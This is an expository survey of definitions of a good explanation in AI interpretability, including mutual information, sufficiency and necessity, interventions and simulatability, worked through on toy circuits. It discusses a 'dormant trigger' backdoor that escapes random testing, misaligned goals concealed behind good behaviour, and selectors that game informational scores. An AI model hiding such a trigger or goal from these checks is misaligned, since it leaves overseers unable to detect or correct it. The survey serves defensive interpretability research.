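# Informational and causal definitions of a good explanation of an AI model

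## Five definitions of a good explanation

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Their explanations can take the form of a list of words in the prompt, a diagram of connected parts, or a sentence in English. They disagree about what makes an explanation good. Some judge it by how much information it carries about the network. Others want it to identify what is enough to produce an output, or what the output depends on, and they test this by changing something and observing the result. Still others judge it by whether it helps someone predict what the network will do. The same explanation can do well on one of these standards and badly on another, so the choice of standard affects what a researcher can safely conclude, especially about whether a model has a goal its developers never intended.

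### Networks and what one can say about them

A neural network takes in numbers that represent a text or an image and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers using fixed weights learned in training. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as a⁽⁰⁾ = x, the computation of each layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the output of the last layer as y. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token.

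The target model is the network under study. An activation is the list of numbers it computes at one layer and position for one input. A component is any part of the network that an explanation can refer to, such as a unit, an attention head (a piece of a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another), or a direction in activation space. It may also be a learned feature, such as those a sparse autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features.

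Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a model, can repeat any computation exactly and can intervene at any point, yet still do not understand the system. They lack a description that is much shorter than the weights and that a person can grasp and use. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

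Explanations come in several forms. One is a set of input features, as when someone says that a classifier called a review positive because of the word "superb". Another is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from that layer, but not that the network uses it. A third is a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them, proposed as the route from input to output. A fourth is a plain-language statement, either the model's own account of its answer or the output of a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation.

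### The five definitions

Let Z stand for whatever the explanation names and Y for the model's output. The first definition makes an explanation good to the extent that Z has high mutual information with Y, which is the number of bits that knowing Z removes, on average, from the uncertainty about Y:

I(Z;Y) = E[ log₂ ( p(z,y) / (p(z) · p(y)) ) ]

If Z and Y are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and Z gives no information about Y. Suppose a model labels half of a set of film reviews positive and half negative, so the uncertainty about its label is one bit. Half of the reviews contain a word of praise. The model labels 90% of those positive, and 10% of the rest. Knowing whether a review contains praise then reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits.

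In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) used this quantity to build a method that searches each input for the k features that carry the most information about the model's output. They proved that the ideal k features are also the ones that let someone who sees only those features encode the output in the shortest expected message. Probes are based on the same quantity, with a property of the input in place of the output.

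Sufficiency, the second definition, concerns what happens when the named part stays and everything else varies. Take an input x, a model f and a set S of input features. Write f[S] for the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others take values drawn at random from some reference distribution. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) counts S as sufficient, up to a tolerance ε, if

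distance( f(x), f[S] ) ≤ ε

Suppose the review model gives "The acting is superb" a 0.95 chance of being positive. If we keep "superb" and repeatedly replace the other words with words from other reviews, the average chance is 0.93. The difference is within a tolerance of 0.05, so "superb" alone is sufficient.

For necessity one varies the named part and keeps the rest. In loose use, any change in the output will do. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* sets a stricter mark, on which the output has to fall back to f[∅], the model's average over the reference distribution when nothing is kept:

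distance( f[everything except S], f[∅] ) ≤ ε

If the model's average score is 0.50, and replacing "superb" lowers this review's score to 0.52, the word is necessary as well as sufficient. If the review were "The acting is superb and moving", the word "moving" might keep the score high by itself. In that case, "superb" would be sufficient but not necessary. Both definitions apply to components inside the network as well as to input features.

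The word "sufficient" can mean either that a feature is enough to predict the model's output or that the output would persist if everything else changed. Suppose a hospital's model labels brain scans as showing a bleed or not, and one scan in ten shows one. Some scans have an emergency-room tag in the corner, and every tagged scan shows a bleed, but the model responds only to the tissue. Anyone who sees the tag can predict the output with certainty. But if we keep the tag and swap in the tissue of a randomly chosen patient, the model reports a bleed only one time in ten, so the tag is sufficient only in the first sense.

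*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for both readings. The predictive one is P(y | x), the probability of the output given the feature, which for the tag is 1. The causal one, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the output would be y if someone set the feature to x, given that the feature was in fact x′ and the output y′. For the tag this is 0, because the model still reports no bleed when the tag is pasted onto a healthy, untagged scan. Necessity also has a predictive formula, P(x | y), which is the share of bleed reports that carry the tag, and a causal one, which is the probability that a given bleed report would have disappeared without the tag.

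Watson and colleagues accept both readings and object to calling the non-causal one incorrect. That seems right as long as the reader can tell which one is meant, but often the reader can't, because both use the same formula. The reference distribution determines which reading applies. If the rest of the scan is filled in from other tagged scans, f[S] is a prediction from the tag, whereas if it is filled in from all scans, f[S] is close to an experiment on the tag. Two researchers could therefore both calculate the tag's "sufficiency" correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

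The fourth definition removes the ambiguity by putting the experiment into the notation. Pearl writes do(Z = z) for the act of setting Z to z from outside and letting the rest of the computation run on. The expression p(Y | Z = z) describes the outputs in cases where Z happens to equal z, and p(Y | do(Z = z)) describes the outputs after someone has made it so. The interventional effect of a component is the difference the setting makes:

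effect = E[ Y | do(Z = z) ] − E[ Y ]

Researchers can also compare two settings with each other. Two especially common interventions are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and interchange intervention, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes as its benchmark a 2025 experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature associated with Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. Šekrst and Geld note that the features belonged to a more readable network trained to imitate the original. But the changed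 answer came from the original model, so the test is partly independent of the imitation.

Simulatability, the last of the five, is the improvement that an explanation makes to a reader's predictions of the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact version of the test. A reader R sees an input x, the model's answer y and an altered input x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. The reader then guesses again with the explanation e in hand:

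first guess = R(x, y, x′)
second guess = R(x, y, e, x′)
simulatability = accuracy of second guesses − accuracy of first guesses

The test uses altered inputs because an explanation might simply give away the answer it was written for. Testing on altered inputs is called counterfactual simulatability. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that it also answers "yes" for penguins. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model, even though some birds can't fly. The paper's measure, precision, is the share of altered questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, excluding those on which the explanation allows no inference. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the before-and-after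 test with both people and language models as judges.

Such a test does not involve looking inside the network, so any explanation that leads the reader to the right guess counts as good, even if it describes the mechanism falsely. Conversely, Chen and colleagues remark that the raw weights are a perfectly accurate account of a model but almost useless to a person who wants to predict its behavior.

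### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, where a language model turns down a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses refusal. In the table, h is an activation at a chosen layer, or a re-description of one.

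| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h help predict refusal, so that p(y \| h) ≠ p(y)? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does setting h from outside change how often the model refuses, so that p(y \| do(h = h̃)) ≠ p(y)? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. |
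| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the jailbreak worked, what change to h would have produced a refusal? | For this run of the model, the change would have caused refusal. | The same change works on other inputs. |

The first two definitions differ in that the first requires only correlation, while the second requires causation. An earlier layer may encode a different concept, such as that the prompt mentions weapons, which affects both the activation and the refusal. A probe would then predict refusal very well from an activation that has no influence on it. An intervention rules this out, but it doesn't rule out other pathways. If three separate pathways can each cause a refusal, intervening on one of them will work, but a researcher who then writes of "the" refusal mechanism is claiming more than the evidence supports.

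A researcher can run the same prompt through a neural network again with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot repeat a patient's treatment under identical conditions. But this may not be enough to support a counterfactual claim, the third rung. Such a claim also requires a decision about what stays fixed while the activation changes, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open research question when swapping activations gives the counterfactual answer.

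Mutual information belongs on the first rung of the causal ladder and interventional effect on the second. The rung for sufficiency and necessity depends on how they are defined. P(y | x) is an association, but Joshi and colleagues place the claim that a component was necessary for one particular output on the third rung. Simulatability does not fit the ladder well. Changing the question is an intervention on the input, but the result describes only a reader's guesses and does not involve the model's components.

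Published work often blurs these distinctions. For 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of the method with the rung the wording suggests. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. This was a pilot study, and its results depend on judgments about what verbs such as "encodes" imply. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology and do not consider the papers' findings unreliable.

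Some definitions require both informational and causal evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting earlier criteria, say that an activation represents a property only if it meets three conditions. First, it must have high mutual information with the property. Second, removing that information must hurt the model's performance on the task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so patching in the information from another input should make the model treat an input without the property as if it had it. A probe tests only the first condition.

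### Barometers and flagpoles

Philosophers of science had much the same dispute about explanation in general decades earlier. In Carl Hempel's account, developed from the 1940s on, explaining an event means giving an argument that it was to be expected. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gave the counterexample of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so the argument that Jones would avoid it is valid and has true premises, but the pills do not explain why he did.

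Salmon proposed statistical relevance instead. Within a class A, a factor C helps to explain an outcome B only if it changes the probability of B:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The pills make a difference among women but not among men. Statistical relevance of this kind is closely related to mutual information, which is zero exactly when learning the value of one variable never changes the probabilities of the other. Both face the obvious objection that a falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing one. Salmon replied that once we know the air pressure has dropped across the whole area, the barometer adds nothing to the forecast, so the pressure "screens off" the barometer. He could say this without mentioning causes.

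The reply works for the barometer but not in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that different causal structures can produce the same statistics. If B causes both A and C, the pattern of dependence is the same as when A causes B and B causes C. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

The length of a flagpole's shadow can be used to predict the pole's height, but it does not explain it. With the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. At 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The same formula gives the height from the shadow, even though it is the height that explains the shadow. Mutual information is symmetric, I(Z;Y) = I(Y;Z), so it cannot be used to determine which variable explains the other.

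James Woodward's interventionist account uses interventions to distinguish causes from effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he takes C to cause E if some possible intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. An explanation then answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to eight metres, but shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged. For a network, the relevant causal order is the one inside the computation, which may reverse the order in the world. In a program that estimates heights from photographs of shadows, the shadow is the cause and the reported height is the effect.

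Woodward's account also allows for degrees. Hooke's law explains the force of a spring for moderate stretches, even though it fails once the spring breaks. Similarly, a finding about refusal can explain a model's behaviour on the tested prompts even if it fails on new jailbreaks. Critics argue that the account always favours the lowest level of description, since the finest detail answers the most what-if questions. The best explanation of a network would then be its full list of weights, which suggests that a definition of a good explanation must make some allowance for the reader.

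### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning, and plausible if it satisfies the people who read it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) takes these terms, which are the usual ones, from work by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020. User satisfaction, meaning how clear, convincing or helpful readers say an explanation is, measures plausibility. It is not one of the five definitions, and even high satisfaction is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

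A plausible explanation can fail to predict a model's other answers, as in a 2023 example from Chen and colleagues. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, but GPT-4 said no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. Across their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. They concluded that training models to win human approval might not make their explanations more precise.

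Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match as well. For example, a multiplication table and a procedure for repeated addition agree on every product they both cover, so someone who described one as the other would be right about the outputs but wrong about the mechanism. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They therefore measure faithfulness with proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. The first four definitions are best seen as candidates for such a proxy. Simulatability falls between the two camps because it checks the reader's beliefs against the model's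 behaviour but not against its internals.

A misaligned internal goal is an objective that a model acquired in training, that its developers did not intend, and that steers its behaviour in at least some situations. A model with such a goal may behave well as long as the goal and its instructions call for the same actions, and an explanation of that good behaviour can be clear, accurate and satisfying without mentioning the goal. Someone trying to detect the goal needs an explanation that would have been different if the goal had been absent. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that a tool reveals a model's true thoughts will take the lack of any alarming sentence as proof that nothing is wrong.

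## Four small circuits on which the definitions disagree

In a circuit with only one or two units, one can check every input and calculate what each definition gives. Whoever designs the circuit also knows the right explanation, because they chose the wiring. The four circuits here are extreme cases, but parts of real networks behave similarly. In the first three, A and B are independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, h1 and h2 are units, and Y is the output.

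### The idle copy

h1 = A, h2 = A, Y = h1

Both units copy the coin, but only h1 has a connection to the output. On half of the inputs h2 and Y are both 0, and on the other half they are both 1. If they were unrelated, each of these combinations would have a probability of only ¼, so

I(h2;Y) = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit

A fair coin has only one bit of uncertainty, so h2 gets the highest possible score. Yet changing h2 doesn't alter Y on any input. Ay and Polani (2006) give the same example in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. Two copies of a coin share 1 bit, but the information flow from one to the other, which they calculate from interventions, is 0.

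A researcher who looked only at h2 and Y might conclude that Y copies h2. This false account predicts Y correctly on 100% of ordinary inputs. To test it, the researcher can replace h2 with its value on a randomly chosen input. The account then implies that Y will equal the new value, but Y still equals A. The new value and A are independent coin flips, so the account is now right on only 50% of inputs.

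One possible repair is to measure how much information each unit adds once the other is known. Given h1, the idle h2 adds 0 bits, as it should. But given h2, the working unit h1 also adds 0 bits, because the two are always equal. Vergara and Estévez (2015) point out in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* that a rule of this kind for choosing input variables would discard both copies of a duplicated variable.

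A score calculated from the same observations has the same problem even if it is called causal. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) considers an output that copies the first of two identical inputs, and assigns the pair 1 bit of "redundant causality". Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, objects that a measure of causality has to be based on interventions. The example supports this objection, because changing the second input alone would not change the output.

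This example doesn't establish how often the disagreement matters in practice. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, describe a similar unit, whose outgoing weights are all zero. But when they cut connections in trained networks, those carrying more information about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, contributed more to biased outputs.

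### Parity

h1 = A, h2 = B, Y = h1 XOR h2

XOR gives 1 if the two units differ and 0 if they match. The four equally likely cases for (h1, h2) are therefore (0,0), which gives 0, (0,1) and (1,0), which give 1, and (1,1), which gives 0. Whatever the value of h1, Y is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Every combination of h1 and Y has a probability of ¼, exactly what it would be if they were unrelated, so

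I(h1;Y) = 4 × ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0 bits

The same goes for h2. Together, though, the two units determine Y. Each case has a probability of ¼, against ¼ × ½ = ⅛ if the pair and the output were unrelated, and

I(h1,h2;Y) = 4 × ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) = 1 bit

Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call this synergistic information, because the pair carries it and neither member does.

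Flipping either unit flips Y every time. One might expect the average interventional effect to reflect this, but it does not:

E[Y | do(h1 = 1)] − E[Y | do(h1 = 0)] = ½ − ½ = 0

Raising h1 from 0 to 1 raises Y when h2 is 0 and lowers Y when h2 is 1, so the two effects cancel out in the average. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) rejects the average effect as a measure of causal strength because of this example.

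Both zeros depend on the coins being fair. If each coin comes up 1 with probability p, the size of the average effect is |1 − 2p|, according to Jansma. With p = 0.9, the size is 0.8 and h1 alone carries roughly 0.21 bits of information about Y, although the wiring is the same.

Venkatesh and colleagues avoid the zero by crediting a unit with the most information it carries given any set of other units in its layer, including the empty set. For information about Y, this measure gives each parity unit 1 bit, since h1 determines Y once h2 is known, but it also gives the idle copy 1 bit.

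### Backup

h1 = A, h2 = A, Y = h1 OR h2

OR outputs 1 if at least one unit is 1. Networks can easily implement it. For example, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds an OR from a single ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Setting h1 to 0 never changes Y, because h2 keeps Y at 1 when A is 1, and h1 is already 0 when A is 0. The same is true of h2. Setting both to 0 forces Y to 0, which changes Y on the 50% of inputs where A is 1. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

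For sufficiency, we keep h1 and replace h2 with a fresh coin. If A is 1, Y stays at 1 whatever the coin does. If A is 0, Y stays at 0 only when the new coin is 0. The share of outputs preserved is

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

So h1 is fully sufficient for an output of 1 but not for an output of 0, and the average hides this.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken with only one of the rocks, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller advises researchers to activate components that are off as well as remove those that are on. This works here because setting h1 to 1 changes Y on the 50% of inputs where A is 0.

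*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the two experiments noising and denoising. Noising runs the circuit on A = 1 with h1 set to its value from A = 0. Y stays at 1, so h1 is not necessary. Denoising runs the circuit on A = 0 with h1 set to its value from A = 1. Y becomes 1, so h1 is sufficient to restore that output. If the gate were AND instead of OR, both units would be required, so noising would find each unit and denoising would miss it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that noising cannot recover a complete OR gate and denoising cannot recover a complete AND gate.

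Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show where the missing effect goes. They split the noising result into the component's pure effect, which is what denoising measures, and its interaction with the rest of the network:

interaction = Y(A = 1) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(A = 0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

The pure effect of h1 is 1, but the backup cancels it, so noising gives 1 − 1 = 0. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons in a language model; the group tolerates the loss of any one member in much the same way.

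The backup circuit and the idle copy produce the same records on ordinary inputs. In both, A, h1, h2 and Y are all 0 half of the time and all 1 the other half. Any score calculated from these records alone must therefore be the same for h2 in both circuits, however much data there is, even though h2 has no connection to the output in the idle copy and can produce an output of 1 by itself in the backup circuit. Ay and Polani give another pair of mechanisms that produce identical records but have information flows of 1 bit and about 0.31 bits.

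### The dormant trigger

h = T, Y = T

Here T is 1 when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and this happens on 0.1% of inputs. The single unit h detects the trigger and passes its value to the output, where Y = 1 means that the model misbehaves. Since h determines Y completely, the information equals the whole uncertainty about Y:

I(h;Y) = 0.001 log₂(1 ÷ 0.001) + 0.999 log₂(1 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits

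The figure is small because Y is almost always 0, which leaves little uncertainty to remove. Switching h off changes 0.1% of outputs, including every case of misbehaviour, and switching it on changes the other 99.9%.

The false account "it always behaves" predicts 99.9% of outputs, so the true account, which predicts 100%, improves a reader's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Replacing h with its value on a random input exposed the false account of the idle copy, but it doesn't expose this one. That value is also 0 on 99.9% of inputs, so the false account is still right 99.9% of the time.

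The chance that 1,000 random test inputs don't include the trigger is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case h and Y are 0 on every input, so the information is 0 bits. Switching h off changes 0% of outputs, and switching it on changes 100%. "It always behaves" is then correct on every test input.

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, distinguish factual influence from potential influence. In a city with very few smokers, smoking causes little of the lung cancer, but it could cause a great deal if more people smoked. They measure potential influence as the most information a cause could carry about its effect, however often each value of the cause occurred. For the trigger this is 1 bit, which h reaches when it is on half of the time. Janzing and colleagues prefer the factual version, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate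 from sparse data.

Switching h on is the only one of these tests that reveals the danger when the trigger is missing. But it would change 100% of outputs even if no possible input could turn h on, so it can't establish that the model would ever misbehave in use. The researcher also has to know which component to activate and what value to give it, which is trivial for one unit with two values but not for a large network.

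### Where each definition goes wrong

The table covers one unit from each circuit. Its last column gives the results for the dormant trigger when no test input contains it.

| | Idle copy (h2) | Parity (h1) | Backup (h1) | Dormant trigger (h) | Trigger absent from tests (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about Y | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.0114 bits | 0 bits |
| Information from both units | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | – | – |
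| Outputs changed by setting the unit to 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Outputs changed by setting the unit to 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Outputs changed by setting both units to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Outputs changed by flipping the unit | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect of 1 instead of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs preserved when the other unit is random | 50% | 50% | 75% | – | – |
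| A false account | "Y copies h2" | "Y copies h1" | "Y copies h1" | "It always behaves" | "It always behaves" |
| Its accuracy on ordinary inputs | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Its accuracy when the unit takes its value from a random input | 50% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 100% |

Mutual information is misleading in all four circuits because it describes how values occur together, which depends on the inputs as well as the wiring. It gives the maximum score to an idle copy that does nothing, zero to a parity unit on which every output depends, and almost zero to the trigger. In the backup circuit, the score of 1 bit looks reasonable, but the idle copy gets the same score.

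Sufficiency misses the parity units, since keeping only one of them preserves Y no more often than chance, and necessity misses the backup units. Both handle the idle copy correctly, but sufficiency does so only if the replacement values come from all inputs, as with the emergency-room tag. In the dormant trigger, h is necessary for every instance of misbehaviour, but its average necessity over all inputs is only 0.1%.

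The interventional effect is always 0 for the idle copy, as it should be. In the other circuits, it depends on the intervention. Setting h1 to 0 misses the backup, and the average effect misses parity. The choice of intervention also matters in real networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found that setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's correct answers, while replacing their values with those from other questions barely did.

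Simulatability on ordinary inputs gives high scores to false accounts in every circuit except parity. Altered inputs can show that "it always behaves" is false, but only if some of them contain the trigger. They can't show that "Y copies h2" is false, because h2 equals Y on every input. Only an intervention on h2 can show that.

Flipping the unit comes closest to a good general test, because it gives 0% for the idle copy and a substantial figure in every other case. But it gives 50% for the backup because flipping h1 from 0 to 1 always changes the output and flipping it from 1 to 0 never does. A developer who removed h1 to prevent an output of 1 would therefore fail every time. For the trigger, flipping gives 100% whether the trigger appears in half of the inputs or in none.

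Janzing and colleagues use a more elaborate measure. They cut a connection, feed its open end random draws from the unit's usual values, and measure in bits how far this shifts the distribution of outputs. The idle copy gets 0 bits and the parity unit 1 bit. The backup unit gets half a bit, because the cut shifts the distribution by 1 bit when A is 0 and not at all when A is 1. These three results are sensible, but the trigger gets only 0.0114 bits. Replacing the usual values with the most informative ones, as Gao and colleagues do, would raise the trigger's score to 1 bit, however rare the trigger was.

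No single number can be right in all four circuits, because people want to know different things about them. The figure is 0.1% for how often h changes what the model does in ordinary use, and 99.9% for how much the model's behavior would change if h were active. A score that gives one of these figures leaves out the other, and a score in between measures neither. In the parity and backup circuits, a score for one unit also cannot show what happens when both units change. In the parity circuit, flipping either unit alone always changes Y, but flipping both leaves Y unchanged.

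## What can be proved about informational definitions

### Searching for informative features

The small circuits had so few parts that one could calculate the information in each of them. A 200-word review contains 19,900 different pairs of words, so anyone who wants the most informative pair needs a way to search. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen and colleagues train a second network, the selector, to do this. It reads the whole input X and picks a set S of k features, where the user chooses k. The ideal selector solves

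maximise I(X_S;Y), where S = selector(X)

Here X_S stands for the chosen features and Y for the target model's output. Solving this exactly is out of reach, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. They start by rewriting the information as

I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + E[ log₂ p(Y | X_S) ]

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees a feature. The selector has no influence on H(Y), which leaves the other term. Nobody knows the true probabilities p(Y | X_S), so another network, the predictor, supplies estimates q(Y | X_S). Wrong estimates can only lower the average, which gives

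I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log₂ q(Y | X_S) ]

Training raises the right-hand side, which also raises a lower bound on the information. In principle, every possible set of features needs its own predictor. Chen and colleagues use a single predictor, which receives the full input with zeros in place of the features the selector left out. Networks learn by small adjustments, but a feature is either selected or not, so during training Chen and colleagues multiply each feature by a random weight between 0 and 1. After training, they keep the k features that the selector scores highest.

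The selector and the predictor are trained together. After training, a single pass through the selector explains a new input, whereas older methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP rerun the target model thousands of times for each input.

### How a selection can spell out the answer

As Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed, this objective can give a perfect score to a worthless explanation. Suppose that every film review begins with the words "This film", and that a model calls half of the reviews positive and half negative. The selector may highlight one word. It highlights "This" when the model's label is positive and "film" when the label is negative. The predictor soon learns to answer "positive" when it receives "This" and "negative" when it receives "film", and it is always right:

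I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

No explanation can score higher. But both words occur in every review, so neither is related to the label, and the whole bit of information comes from which one the selector selects.

The general proof needs only that the output is a fixed function of the input and that there are at least as many features as classes.

1. The selector reads the whole input, so it can work out the class for itself.
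2. Number the classes from 1 to K and the features from 1 to D. Since K is at most D, the selector can highlight feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on.
3. The predictor looks at which position is filled and ignores the value there. It gives the right class a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, the highest value possible.
4. If the method also charges for each highlighted feature, a selection of two or more costs extra and gains nothing. The best selection therefore never contains more than one.

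Jethani and colleagues state the result for methods that penalize the number of features selected. Chen and colleagues instead fix that number at k, and the same trick reaches the maximum when k = 1.

The choice of a single pixel can encode which digit an image shows. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the choice can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Ordinary training does find such an encoding. When Jethani and colleagues trained the method on handwritten digits with k = 1, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time from a single pixel.

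An honest selector can still tie for the highest score when one feature determines the output, as when "superb" determines the label. When no single feature is enough, an honest selector scores lower than one that signals the output through its choice of feature. For example, if the output is the parity of two fair coins A and B, either coin alone carries 0 bits about it, but a selector that highlights A when the output is 1 and B when it is 0 scores a full bit.

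Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best selection leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found the same omission in a language model's account of its own answers. They wrote reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge the sentiment and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Someone who read only the list would conclude that the second sentence was irrelevant.

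### Closing the loophole

Jethani and colleagues propose training the predictor separately, on features chosen by coin flips. The flips don't depend on the class, so the predictor can learn only from the features' values. It would give "This" a 50% chance of coming from a positive review. In the resulting test, EVAL-X, the accuracy of the single-pixel explanations falls from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Selections from REAL-X, their method for training a selector with such a predictor, reach 86.7%.

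Two radiologists also compared the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, judging which gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and Chen and colleagues' method 3.57. This is evidence that REAL-X's selections look plausible to doctors. But if a model relied on something medically absurd, doctors would rank an accurate explanation of it last.

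Puli and colleagues turned the loophole into a formal definition. An explanation encodes if, for some selections v that actually occur, the output depends on the fact of the selection even after one knows the selected values a:

p( y | x_v = a, and the selector chose v ) ≠ p( y | x_v = a )

For a positive review in the example, the left side is 100% and the right side is 50%. If an explanation does not encode, any predictive power it has comes from the values it shows.

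Their definition shows that EVAL-X is only a partial repair. Take three fair coins a, b and c. When c is 1, the output equals a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. A selector that may show only one coin shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. This encodes, because the choice gives away c. Under EVAL-X, the predictor knows only that a coin matches the output 70% of the time on average, so the score is

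0.9 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ −0.64 bits

Always showing c scores −1 bit and always showing a scores −0.88 bits. Neither explanation encodes, yet both score lower than the one that does. The best possible score is −0.47 bits, which comes from showing c along with the coin it points to. Puli and colleagues prove that the best score under EVAL-X always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. But people usually ask for explanations too short to reach that score, and the guarantee doesn't hold for those.

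Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty proportional to the information that the selector's choice of inputs gives about the output beyond what the selected values give. In the coin example, that information is about 0.15 bits. With the multiplier of 20 from their experiments, the encoding explanation's score drops to about −3.6 bits, while the honest explanations' scores don't change. They prove that for any encoding explanation and any honest one, a large enough multiplier gives the honest one the higher score. A large multiplier also magnifies errors in estimating the penalty, so in practice an honest explanation can still score lower.

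None of these repairs makes the score causal. In the brain-scan example, a selector that always highlights the corner with the emergency-room tag doesn't encode, since it makes the same choice every time. But the tag predicts the model's output, so highlighting it raises the selector's score even though the model never uses the tag.

### Why a deeper layer never holds more information

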